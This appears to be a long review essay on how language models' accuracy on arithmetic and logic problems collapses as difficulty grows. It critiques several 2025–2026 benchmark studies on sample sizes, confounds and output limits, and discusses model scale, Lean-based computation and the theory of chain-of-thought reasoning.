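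The remaining four dimensions gave less regular results. No model fell below 75% on any type of operation. In multiplication, some of the smaller models failed at four digits, while GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 100% up to eight digits, and all seven models scored zero at 15 digits. Plain sums became unreliable beyond about 26 numbers. The number of solution methods made no consistent difference. Most models nearly always failed at factoring quadratics, which has one standard method, and all of them could simplify algebraic identities, which have several.

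### Five dimensions and a claimed limit

Patil and colleagues argue that five of the nine dimensions are enough for a full profile of a model's algebra: nesting depth, parallel products, operations per branch, repeated terms and chained steps. They drop length because a long expression is nearly always deeply nested or has many chained steps. They drop the number of digits because large numbers caused serious trouble only in multiplication, and the number of solution methods because difficulty seemed to depend on which operations a problem used. They also leave out the type of operation, but only because the 12 types were too easy, and they recommend adding harder ones from calculus.

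The reduction from nine dimensions to five is based on the shapes of the curves and on arguments about what each dimension measures. A stronger test would check whether a model's results on the five dimensions predict its results on the other four, or on algebra problems from other sources. The best evidence that two of the five are distinct comes from Llama 3 8B, which summed 12 products without error but mostly failed when each branch had three operations.

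All seven models are transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier parts of the text, and it has no separate registers for storing intermediate values. The study's boldest claim is that this is why every model fails between 20 and 30 parallel products, and that neither more parameters nor more training data would help.

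However, the models had been told to work step by step. A model that does so can write down each product and look it up later in the text. It can also keep a running total, so that it never needs more than one new product and one total at a time, just as a person with pencil and paper can add 30 products without remembering them all. A lack of registers might explain a failure under direct prompting, but it doesn't obviously explain this one.

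The levels are also too far apart to show that the models fail at the same point. After 12 products, the next levels are 20, 25 and 30, so one model could begin to fail at 13 products and another at 19, and their curves would look alike.

### What the study can say about chain of thought

Every model in *Beyond Accuracy* wrote out its steps, so the results show that cliffs occur with CoT, but not that CoT caused them or made them harder to see. CoT probably helped on these problems, as it did on multi-step arithmetic in the comparison of 25 tasks described earlier. If direct prompting would have failed at two chained steps, CoT moved the cliff from two steps to four or more, but this shift can't be measured because no model was tested answering directly.

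The study also included no reasoning models. These are transformers too, so if the transformer design imposed a limit of 30 products, that limit should apply to them as well.

The paper's description of the experiment doesn't mention a limit on how many tokens a model may write. This matters because longer problems need longer answers, and a model that reaches the limit before writing its final line scores zero even if every step so far is correct.

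*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this effect can be. The study tested 22 reasoning models on logic puzzles about people whose clothes, music and other attributes change from one statement to the next. Each model had a limit of about 32,000 tokens for the puzzle and answer combined. At 250 statements, Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded the limit in 268 of 350 attempts, so it could not have scored above 23% at that length even with flawless logic. GPT-5 exceeded it in 32. Without the error counts, a reader would probably attribute the gap between the two models to a difference in reasoning ability.

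An output limit may not explain everything in *Beyond Accuracy*. Qwen3 235B got more than 40% of plain sums right when they had 101 numbers, and writing out a hundred additions takes at least as much space as working through 30 products. The scores of exactly zero are also strange. The total of 30 single-digit products is usually in the hundreds, so the scoring would accept an answer off by two or three. Seven models missed by more than that every time, which suggests a shared cause, possibly in the test setup. Reading a sample of the wrong answers would be the quickest way to find out.

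### Zero out of how many?

With 50 problems at a level, accuracy can only be a multiple of 2%. The paper repeatedly reports scores of 17% and 67%, which would mean 8.5 and 33.5 correct answers. Those scores fit six problems per level much better (1/6 and 4/6). Some models also scored 25% on chains, which fits four problems or a multiple of four.

Scores of 17% and 67% can't come from 50 problems. At one point the paper recommends a shorter test with "50 per dimension", and if that was the number actually used, it would explain the scores, though this is a guess. Fifty problems spread over eight depths is about six each, and over 12 chain lengths about four each.

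The number of problems determines how much a score of zero can rule out. If a model's true accuracy is p, its chance of getting all n problems wrong is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The largest true accuracy that would still produce a complete failure 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

A model that got none of 50 problems right almost certainly has a true accuracy below about 6%, but a model that got none of six right could have a true accuracy as high as about 39%. Similarly, a model that got all six right could have a true accuracy as low as about 61%.

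The usual formula for error bars hides this uncertainty. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which describes how averages behave in large samples, and puts the standard error at √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed accuracy and n is the number of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that this is zero whenever a model gets everything right or everything wrong, which wrongly suggests certainty. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. They recommend either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works well in small samples. The Wilson interval extends to 7% for zero out of 50 and to 39% for zero out of six.

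The main finding holds despite the small samples. GPT-4o Mini scored zero at all eight chain lengths from five to 12. Even with only four problems at each length, that would be 32 failures in a row, and its average accuracy over that range would almost certainly be below 9%. The position and sharpness of the cliff are less certain. With four problems, a score of zero at five steps alone would be compatible with a true accuracy of up to 53%, so accuracy might fall gradually over several steps.

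The counting problems have a related limitation, because each one repeats a single number, which is one digit long in all the paper's examples. If that holds throughout, there are at most nine different problems at each level, however many the program generates. A model also tends to get those nine right or wrong together, since one that miscounts 60 sevens will probably miscount 60 fives. Bowyer and colleagues found that ordinary error bars are too narrow for groups of related questions like these.

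### Changes that bring other changes with them

In arithmetic, it is hard to vary one kind of difficulty while holding everything else constant. Going from a sum of 12 products to a sum of 30 raises the number of multiplications from 12 to 30, but it also raises the number of additions from 11 to 29 and the length from 47 numbers and symbols to 119. The extra length may matter, because the models' accuracy on plain sums began to vary widely at 75 numbers and symbols, and a sum of 20 products, the next level after 12, has 79. Length can't be the only cause of Qwen3 235B's errors on sums of products, since it handled much longer plain sums. For the other models, it is hard to separate the effect of length from the effect of more multiplications.

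Nesting depth has a different problem. Patil and colleagues say that an expression of depth d requires a model to hold 2ᵈ partial results at once, which would be 64 at depth six. That number describes a tree in which every branch splits in two at every level. The expressions in the test branch on one side only. The one in the table above, which the paper gives as an example of depth six, contains just nine numbers, so it can't produce 64 partial results. It can be solved from the inside out:

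3 × 4 = 12, then 3 + 12 = 15, 5 × 15 = 75, 2 + 75 = 77, 5 × 77 = 385, 6 + 385 = 391, 7 × 391 = 2,737 and 3 + 2,737 = 2,740.

The nesting test has only one intermediate result at any moment. (By the paper's own definition, the depth is also eight, not six.) It is therefore very similar to the test of chained steps, except that the chain starts in the innermost brackets instead of on the left. This weakens the case for counting them as two of five separate dimensions.

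If nesting depth and chain length measure nearly the same thing, GPT-4o Mini's results are puzzling. It solved some nested expressions of depth six, each of which takes at least six dependent operations, but no five-step chains. It also got more than two thirds of plain sums of 11 numbers right. Those take ten additions, though a model can do them in any order. So five dependent steps can't be a general limit for this model, and something else about the chains must have contributed. One candidate is the size of the running result, which can reach six digits because the chains include multiplication.

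The researchers attribute the failures on long chains to errors that build up from step to step. They say that with a 5% chance of error at each step, the chance of having made an error exceeds 50% by step 12. It would actually be 46%, so the model would still be right 54% of the time, but the curves are at zero. A constant error rate also cannot explain a fall from 100% to 0% when the chain grows by one step, since a model that nearly always gets four steps right must be very reliable on each of them.

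The lenient scoring affects some dimensions more than others. When a model multiplies two eight-digit numbers, its answer can be off by 0.5%, so only the first two or three digits of the 15- or 16-digit product need to be right. This may explain how GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku could score 100%. By contrast, Dziri and colleagues, whose work the paper cites, found that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 59% on three-digit multiplication to 4% on four-digit. In the counting test, a model can be off by one when counting 200 or more terms and still pass.

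The paper also contradicts itself. The main text says that all models score 100% with up to three operations per branch, but also that Llama 3 8B scores 17% at three. The appendix says that all models score 100% only up to two. According to the main text, Claude 3.5 Haiku is the most resilient model as operations increase, scoring 20% at 12 operations when all others score zero. According to the appendix, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3 last longest, still scoring 100% at five operations, where Claude has dropped to 67%. On nesting depth, the main text says that Claude outperforms DeepSeek V3 and cites this as evidence that size isn't decisive, but in the appendix Claude fails first. These conflicts affect any ranking of the models, though accuracy falls steeply in both versions.

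### Nine puzzles, six levels

In a second 2026 study, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models. Building on earlier puzzle experiments at Apple, they tested six reasoning models on nine puzzles, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and the Tower of Hanoi. Each puzzle has a finite number of possible states and strict rules about what counts as valid, so a program can check a whole solution. Each puzzle's prompt stayed the same at every difficulty level.

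Averaged over all models and puzzles, the pass rate fell with each level, most steeply between the third and the fourth. GPT-5 Pro did best, with about 80% of its attempts correct. On Boolean satisfiability, where the solver must set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, GPT-5 Pro passed all six levels, while most of the other models failed from the third level on. Utsho and colleagues note that Rubik's Cube has a high average pass rate only because the models did well on its early levels. All six models solved the first three levels, but only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the sixth.

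These results fit the idea that averages hide cliffs, but the study can't establish how sharp the cliffs are. The researchers define the threshold of "collapse" as the point where accuracy falls fastest, and even a gradually falling curve has such a point. Their description of the method also omits how many puzzles each model attempted at each level, and they report each combination of model, puzzle and level as a single pass, fail or collapse.

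If a model is tested only once at each level, a gradual decline could easily look like a cliff. For example, if its chance of success fell evenly over five levels, from 90% to 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, more than half of all runs would show only successes up to some level and only failures after it.

Some of the levels also change several things at once. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river without breaking rules about who may be left together, and the puzzle can get harder with more people or a smaller boat. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so going up one level can add far more than one step. The output limit was ample for the easy levels, but the researchers did not raise it for the hard ones. They recorded both unfinished answers and answers that the checking program couldn't read as collapses. Nearly half of Kimi K2 Thinking's attempts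 ended in one of these two ways, and it's unclear how many of those were failures of reasoning.

### What a sound test needs

One kind of difficulty can rarely be isolated perfectly, but a control can often rule out other explanations. In *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026), researchers at Harvard varied the number of items that a model must relate in a single reasoning step. One of their tasks asks for the missing number in a grid, with eight options. If each number is the previous one plus a fixed amount, the model needs only two items at a time, and accuracy was about 91% even on 30-by-30 grids. If each row contains the same 30 numbers in a different order, the model needs all the numbers in the row. On 30-by-30 grids of this second kind, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro fell to about 12%, roughly the rate expected from guessing. The length of the input can't explain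 the difference because the grids are the same size, whereas the sums of 30 products had no such control.

The scoring rule alone can also cause accuracy to fall. Another task in the same study is to identify which species in a family tree independently developed the same genetic pattern. Average accuracy dropped from 35% with four such species to 1% with 25. In a statistical analysis, the number of species explained more of the variation than prompt length or any other measured factor. But an answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the right set. A model that judged each species correctly 90% of the time would name all four correctly in 66% of cases and all 25 in 7%, even if it had no particular difficulty relating many species at once. Reporting accuracy for each species alongside accuracy for the whole set would separate these effects.

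A better test of chained steps might give the model 12 operations at every level and vary only how they depend on each other. The easiest level would have 12 separate one-step problems, the next might have four chains of three steps, and the hardest would have one chain of 12. An answer would count as correct only if every result was right, so each level would require the same number of correct operations. Intermediate results would also have to be similar in size across levels. The easier levels would still have more results to report.

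Each level needs enough distinct problems. If a model fails all of them, the upper limit on its true accuracy is roughly 3 divided by the number of problems, or about 3% for 100 problems. It makes sense to use most of the problems at levels near the drop in accuracy. A first run with widely spaced levels can locate the drop, and a second can test every level around it. Kaiser and colleagues used 100 puzzles for each combination of settings with most of the open-weight models, but only ten with the commercial ones.

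They also sorted the failures into wrong conclusions, answers in the wrong format, and attempts that ran out of tokens. Raising the output limit is a more direct way to test whether it causes failures. In *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL*, raising it from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens tended to improve accuracy by only two or three points on two of the grid tasks, so running out of tokens was probably not the main problem on those tasks.

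Measuring what CoT contributes requires the same model to attempt the same problems with and without it. *ReEfBench* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this, testing several models with their built-in thinking mode on and off. Its logic puzzles need three to 11 layers of inference, with 100 puzzles at each depth. On the deepest puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5 reached an average of 10.3 valid layers with the mode on and 7.8 with it off. The "off" condition still allowed a short chain of thought, so it isn't direct prompting. Deeper puzzles also contain more irrelevant statements, so the test doesn't vary depth alone.

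## Does a larger model move the cliff?

A larger model can score higher on average because it solves more of the easy problems, because its accuracy holds for a few more steps before dropping, or because its accuracy drops more gradually. Only the last two changes help someone whose problems lie beyond the smaller model's drop.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, models with 8 billion and 235 billion parameters failed at the same tested levels on sums of products, so size seemed to make no difference on that task. Results are more mixed for word problems that combine large numbers with several operations.

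### A grid of digits and operations

Liu and Ran (2026), in *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, tested models on GSM-AB, a set of 2,000 word problems in the style of GSM8K. The set has 100 problems for each combination of number length, from three to six digits, and solution length, from two to six operations. Every problem starts as an arithmetic expression with additions, subtractions and multiplications, which a language model turns into a story. In an invented example with three-digit numbers and two operations, a depot receives 214 crates of 356 parts each and ships out 902 parts. The number of parts left is 214 × 356 − 902 = 76,184 − 902 = 75,282.

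Liu and Ran wrote the six-digit problems first. To make the problems with shorter numbers, they kept each expression's structure and replaced only the numbers, so the same 100 structures appear at every number length.

The comparison between operation counts is less controlled. Liu and Ran used different instructions, and partly different language models, to write the problems with few operations and those with many, so the style of the stories changes too. Extra operations can also make the numbers longer, because multiplying two six-digit numbers gives an 11- or 12-digit product that the next operation has to use.

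Serial depth, on the other hand, hardly changes. This is the number of steps a solver must do in order because each needs the previous result. The expressions divide their operations as evenly as possible between two branches, so the depth is two for problems with two or three operations and three for problems with four, five or six. If accuracy falls from four operations to six, greater serial depth can't be the reason.

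The researchers summarise each accuracy curve by the slope of the best-fitting straight line:

digit slope = change in accuracy per added digit, with the number of operations fixed

operation slope = change in accuracy per added operation, with the number of digits fixed

The operation slope is fitted only to problems with two, three or four operations, because several models score close to zero on longer problems. A flat line near zero would wrongly suggest that added difficulty doesn't affect them.

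### Five models on six-digit problems

In one experiment, the models received no extra training and saw a single worked example in the prompt. These are their scores with CoT on the six-digit problems, in per cent:

| Model | 2 operations | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51 | 37 | 26 | 6 | 6 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68 | 50 | 47 | 21 | 12 | 39.6 |
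| Qwen3.5-27B | 73 | 58 | 51 | 27 | 21 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 95 | 94 | 88 | 86 | 76 | 87.8 |

Within the Qwen models, the average rises about fourfold with size. Much of this gain comes from the easier problems, with accuracy on two operations rising from 32% to 73%. Accuracy also drops somewhat later in the larger models. The horizon, the number of steps at which accuracy has fallen to a chosen level (here 50%), is about two operations for the 1.7B model, three for the 8B model and four for the 27B model. Increasing the parameters sixteenfold therefore moved the horizon by about two operations. This estimate is approximate because a score near 50% on 100 problems is uncertain by about ten points either way, and Qwen3-8B scored almost the same on three and four operations.

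The slope is harder to judge because the comparison depends on whether losses are measured in points or as proportions. From two to six operations, Qwen3.5-27B loses 52 points and Qwen3-0.6B loses 32, but the smaller model loses less only because it started at 32%. Between two and four operations, the four Qwen models lose 13.5, 12.5, 10.5 and 11.0 points per operation, in order of size, so their curves are close to parallel. The larger models look better when losses are measured as proportions. At six operations, Qwen3.5-27B keeps 29% of its two-operation accuracy, Qwen3-8B keeps 18% and Qwen3-0.6B keeps none.

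DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a much gentler slope than any of them, but it is a poor test of the effect of size. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, it has 284 billion parameters and activates 13 billion of them for each token. Qwen3.5-27B uses all of its 27 billion, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash has more parameters in total but fewer active ones. In the same report, the base version of V4-Flash did better on most benchmarks than the base version of an older DeepSeek model with more than twice as many total and active parameters. The developers credit V4-Flash's architecture, data and training.

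Liu and Ran's method of selecting problems may also favour DeepSeek models. For stories with four or more operations, they had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write new candidates and then solve them, and kept only those it solved correctly. Of 196 new candidates with six operations and six-digit numbers, 95 passed. This filter removes garbled stories, but it also removes sound problems that DeepSeek-V4-Pro got wrong. The remaining problems may therefore be easier for a closely related model than for another developer's model.

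### Digits and operations together

The average conceals more when both dimensions vary. These are the CoT scores of Qwen3.5-27B on the whole grid, in per cent:

| Digits per number | 2 operations | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 97 | 89 | 85 | 87 | 91.4 |
| 4 | 95 | 92 | 91 | 80 | 82 | 88.0 |
| 5 | 84 | 71 | 56 | 42 | 31 | 56.8 |
| 6 | 73 | 58 | 51 | 27 | 21 | 46.0 |

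The model scores 70.6% on all 2,000 problems, but only two of the 20 combinations score within five points of that. The best scores 99% and the worst 21%.

Going from two to six operations lowers the model's score by 12 points with three-digit numbers and by 52 points with six-digit numbers. If the two effects simply added up, the extra operations would reduce the score on the hardest problems by 12 points and the extra digits would reduce it by 26, leaving 61%. The actual score is 21%. This interaction makes sense because each operation is another chance to miscalculate, and miscalculation is more likely with long numbers.

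If a test raised the number of operations only for three-digit numbers, this model would seem to handle six operations well. Varying one kind of difficulty at a time, as *Beyond Accuracy* does, can find the cliffs that each kind causes on its own but miss a much worse one when problems are hard in both ways.

A slope can also hide how unevenly accuracy falls. Qwen3.5-27B has a digit slope of −16.7 points per digit, but its average accuracy falls by 3.4 points from three to four digits, 31.2 from four to five, and 10.8 from five to six. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a digit slope of −2.5 points, but nearly all of its loss comes between three and four digits.

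### Handing the arithmetic to a program

A model can get one of these problems wrong by miscalculating or by making an error of composition, which means combining the wrong quantities or choosing the wrong operations. To separate the two, Liu and Ran had the same models write a short program in Lean instead of a chain of thought. Lean is best known for checking mathematical proofs, but it also works as an ordinary programming language. The model defines each quantity and writes expressions that combine them, and outside software computes the result. This removes most calculation errors and leaves mainly errors of composition.

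With one worked example in the prompt, the results on six-digit problems were as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Lean, 2 operations | Lean, 4 | Lean, 6 | Lean average | CoT average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53 | 20 | 4 | 26.2 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89 | 68 | 42 | 67.4 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98 | 97 | 85 | 94.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100 | 100 | 92 | 97.8 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 100 | 94 | 98.0 | 87.8 |

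(The averages include the problems with three and five operations.)

Most of Qwen3.5-27B's decline with CoT therefore came from calculation errors. It could nearly always set up a six-operation problem correctly. On the full grid, it trailed DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 18 points with CoT but by less than one point with Lean, so DeepSeek's advantage was almost entirely in arithmetic.

Size makes a much clearer difference once a program does the calculation. On problems with six operations, accuracy then rises from 4% in the smallest model to 85% in the 8B model, whereas with CoT it rises only from 0% to 12%. As the Qwen models grow, the drop caused by composition shifts to problems with considerably more operations, while the drop caused by calculation shifts much less.

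Part of the smallest model's trouble was with Lean itself, since only 72.6% of its programs ran. Liu and Ran avoided most of this problem in their main experiment, in which they fine-tuned the three smallest models on about 1,400 questions. One version of each model learned from solutions in ordinary language and another from Lean programs for the same questions. These are the resulting slopes, in percentage points:

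| Model | CoT, per digit | Lean, per digit | CoT, per operation | Lean, per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −4.1 | −2.8 | −19.4 | −21.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −3.9 | −2.1 | −16.9 | −12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.1 | +0.8 | −11.4 | −3.3 |

Lean reduced the average loss per digit at every model size, but it reduced the loss per operation only in the two larger models. In the smallest, accuracy with Lean fell from 86.5% on two operations to 44.0% on four, although the share of programs that ran barely changed (98.3% and 96.3%). Most of the lost answers came from programs that ran but computed the wrong thing. The model may have misread the story in some cases, and in others it may have calculated a number itself and written the wrong value into the program. The results don't distinguish these cases.

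With CoT, the larger fine-tuned models lose less accuracy per operation, which is the best evidence in the study that size makes the slope gentler. The 8B model loses more per digit than the smaller ones, partly because models that already score near zero have little accuracy left to lose. On six-operation problems, for example, Qwen3-0.6B loses only 1.1 points per digit, while Qwen3-8B loses 9.7.

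Liu and Ran report no confidence intervals for the slopes. If the questions are independent, the standard error of an operation slope is at most about 1.8 points. The smallest model's slightly steeper slope with Lean could then easily be due to chance, but the eight-point difference at 8B probably is not.

The fine-tuned models could write no more than 256 tokens with CoT and 384 with Lean. Long multiplication takes several lines of partial products, so 256 tokens leave little room for six operations on six-digit numbers. The cap may have mattered more on five and six operations, but it probably doesn't explain the decline on shorter problems. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B could write 700 tokens and still lost 10.5 points per operation between two and four operations on six-digit numbers, compared with 11.0 for the fine-tuned version.

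The researchers also turned off the models' built-in reasoning in the runs without fine-tuning. In *PetriBench*, turning off a similar setting reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on easy problems from high to near guessing. Qwen3.5-27B might calculate far more reliably with reasoning on.

Writing a program helps in Python as well as in Lean. In a separate comparison on the six-digit problems, Liu and Ran trained Qwen3-8B to write Python. Between two operations and six, accuracy fell from 100% to 87% with Python, from 98% to 86% with Lean, and from 69% to 11% with CoT. Programs help less where the arithmetic is easier. On three existing arithmetic datasets, the fine-tuned 8B model did at most four points better with Lean than with CoT, and on one of them it did five points worse.

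*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a similar effect of outside computation on GPT-4o. As problems became deeper, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 6.6% in the baseline condition and from 94.2% to 82.3% when the model could delegate the computation to a tool. The decline was about 85% smaller with the tool.

### Where size helps and where it doesn't

*ZebraLogic* (2025) tests models on logic puzzles in which the solver works out from clues who has which attributes. The puzzles' difficulty depends partly on the number of possible arrangements. Among models without built-in reasoning, larger ones did better on small puzzles, but their advantage shrank once there were more than about a million arrangements. Even Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters became much less accurate. More computation at the time of answering also brought diminishing returns on the largest puzzles.

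Models that read images benefit just as unevenly from scale. As the Qwen3.5 models grew from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, their scores rose by 18 to 42 points on six of 13 tasks about block objects and simple 3D scenes, and by at most 6.4 points on the other seven. They improved a lot at judging whether an object would fit into a container, but barely at counting the blocks of each colour. The 27B model got all the counts right for only 3% of objects, compared with 93.3% for people. Fine-tuning it on 800 examples raised its score to 68.6%, so it already had enough parameters to do much better. A score that stays flat as models grow therefore doesn't prove that the architecture has reached a limit.

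Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero (2025), in *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, sorted questions by how much computation they need. They gave five models descriptions of optimisation problems, such as packing items into as few bins as possible, and asked for one number about each. Some numbers, such as the capacity of a bin, appear in the description. Others, such as the largest weight, need a search or a small calculation, and the hardest, such as the average weight, need a calculation over the whole list.

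The models, which ranged from 3 to 120 billion parameters, nearly always found the numbers stated in the description. Each doubling of size went with an extra 5 to 8 points on the middle group and a smaller gain of 3 to 6 points on the hardest, depending on the format of the description. These estimates come from only five models in two families, one of which consists of reasoning models, so they don't isolate the effect of size.

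The experiment also gave the models little room to write out the hardest calculations. Some descriptions list 1,000 weights, and averaging them takes 999 additions. The CoT prompt asked for two to four sentences of reasoning, and even the reasoning models could write only 1,024 tokens.

Still, size did affect whether CoT helped. Da Ros and colleagues found that in the Llama models, CoT lowered accuracy on all three groups at 3 billion parameters, raised it mainly on the two harder groups at 8 billion, and raised it on all three at 70 billion. This repeats, on a smaller scale, the 2022 pattern in which small models wrote steps that didn't improve their answers.

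### Errors on easy problems and errors on hard ones

The high part of the curve, before any drop, also needs examining. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) studied 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks included additions with up to 100 digits, anagrams and science questions, and the researchers scaled difficulty by how often people would expect an average person to fail.

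Larger models with more training to follow instructions gave more correct answers overall but still made errors on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% even at the lowest difficulty. A model could add 50-digit numbers and then fail to add 3,913 and 92. The newer models also declined fewer questions and more often gave plausible wrong answers instead, which made their failures harder to notice.

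These results come from models that are now old. On the easiest problems in GSM-AB, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each got 99 out of 100 right, so newer models are much more reliable at least on short arithmetic problems.

At the hard end, a larger model may fail less often but more erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

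error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. A model that always picks the same wrong option has bias but no variance. The researchers call the variance divided by the total error "error-incoherence". This ratio can rise even when a model improves. For example, if bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, the total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 while error-incoherence rises from 25% to 50%.

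Hägele and colleagues found that in Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, total error on MMLU fell with size at every level of difficulty, and fell fastest on the hardest questions. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, although the researchers describe this second trend as noisy. They measured difficulty by how long the largest model reasoned about a question, a much rougher measure than a count of operations.

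In a second experiment, which used a controlled sequence of steps, the researchers trained small transformers of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. In this setting, the models' ability to identify the right target therefore improved faster with size than their ability to move towards it consistently. Error-incoherence also rose as the sequence went on.

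Averaging several answers can reduce inconsistent errors without a larger model. When Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and bias did not change. Combining several attempts might therefore move the drop further out if a model's failures just beyond its horizon are mostly random, but it would not help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

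Some newer models lose accuracy much more slowly as problems get longer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compares models on 200 logic problems of increasing size. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below 40% on the longest problems, while Gemini 3.1 stayed nearly perfect on a measure that counts only some of the possible errors. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 also declined slowly. The developers have not published the sizes of these models, so the improvement could come from training as easily as from scale. In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026), parameter count predicted accuracy less well than the step at which a model's reasoning first went wrong.

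## Does writing out the steps stop the decline with depth, or only delay it?

A larger model usually has more layers, so it can do more operations in sequence before producing a token, but the number is still fixed. Written steps remove that limit because the model can read its intermediate results and continue from them. In one careful comparison, CoT kept accuracy almost level up to about seven calculations, while accuracy with direct prompting fell steeply. Accuracy is much less certain to stay level at 20 or 100 steps, and on some tasks longer chains are associated with more errors.

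### What a written step adds

A transformer produces each token by sending the text through its stack of layers once, which is called a forward pass. Each layer can combine information from many places in the text at once, but it can build only on what the layers below it have computed. A model with 28 layers therefore has 28 rounds of computation to turn a question into an answer in one forward pass, however many steps the question needs.

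*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on what happens in a model's layers. If a question asks for the mother of the person who sang a certain song, early layers tend to identify the singer and later layers use that to find the mother. A model with too few layers runs out of them before it reaches the answer. Some models find the intermediate fact but fail to use it.

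Each step a model writes out is fed back into its first layer. If a 28-layer model writes ten intermediate results before its answer, it makes at least eleven passes through those layers, and each pass can use what the earlier ones wrote. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. They think this also explains why the rows of dots that Wei and colleagues tried in 2022 didn't help, because the dots carried no results for later passes to use.

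Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can reproduce any circuit of T logic gates (simple operations such as AND, OR and NOT) if it writes T intermediate tokens. In their construction, each token is the output of one gate. Attention fetches the gate's inputs, and the rest of the network computes the output.

The extra power depends on how fast the number of steps grows with the length of the input, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*:

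| Growth in steps, for an input of n tokens | Rough number for n = 1,000 | What the steps add |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (log n) | 10 | Little; no known reasoning problem where they help |
| Linear (n) | 1,000 | Simulating any machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads the input |
| Polynomial (n², n³ and so on) | 1,000,000 or more | Solving every problem that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time |

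Keeping track of five cups as someone shuffles them is an example of the linear case. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that no fixed number of layers is enough to do this for arbitrarily long shuffles. Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on an equivalent task. Without CoT, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five options, but with CoT even shallow models did well. They also trained models to predict the intermediate results without being able to read them back. These did much worse than the models with CoT, so the benefit didn't come only from the extra information in the training data.

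These theorems describe what a transformer could do with some setting of its parameters. As Merrill and Sabharwal point out, they don't show that training will find that setting. Merrill and Sabharwal also use an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual architecture, while Li and colleagues allow different parameters for every input length. Both constructions write every token correctly, which we can't assume a trained model will do. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model for each length in the cup-shuffling experiment, so the results don't show whether a model that has learned short shuffles can continue to longer ones.

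In *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, Yang, Li and Wipf (2025) prove that when models learn a task from examples in the prompt, worked steps can reduce the difficulty of learning the whole task to that of its hardest step. In their tests with existing language models, accuracy improved as the hardest step became easier, regardless of how complex the whole task was. But the proof covers a fixed number of steps, and the bound on the total error depends on the errors at the individual steps.

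### Accuracy by number of steps, with and without CoT

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested whether CoT changes the decline with depth in ordinary models on familiar benchmarks. Three models, Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, answered the same questions with direct prompting and with CoT. The test used 800 questions each from GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU and ARC-Challenge (school science), and all 164 programming problems in HumanEval.

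Kurtulush publicly registered the hypotheses and main statistical tests before most of the data came in, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Kurtulush disclosed in the registration that one model's overall scores on GSM8K and MMLU were already known. Kurtulush predicted that CoT would help a great deal on the two mathematics benchmarks, which need many dependent steps, and would do nothing or even harm on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, which mostly don't.

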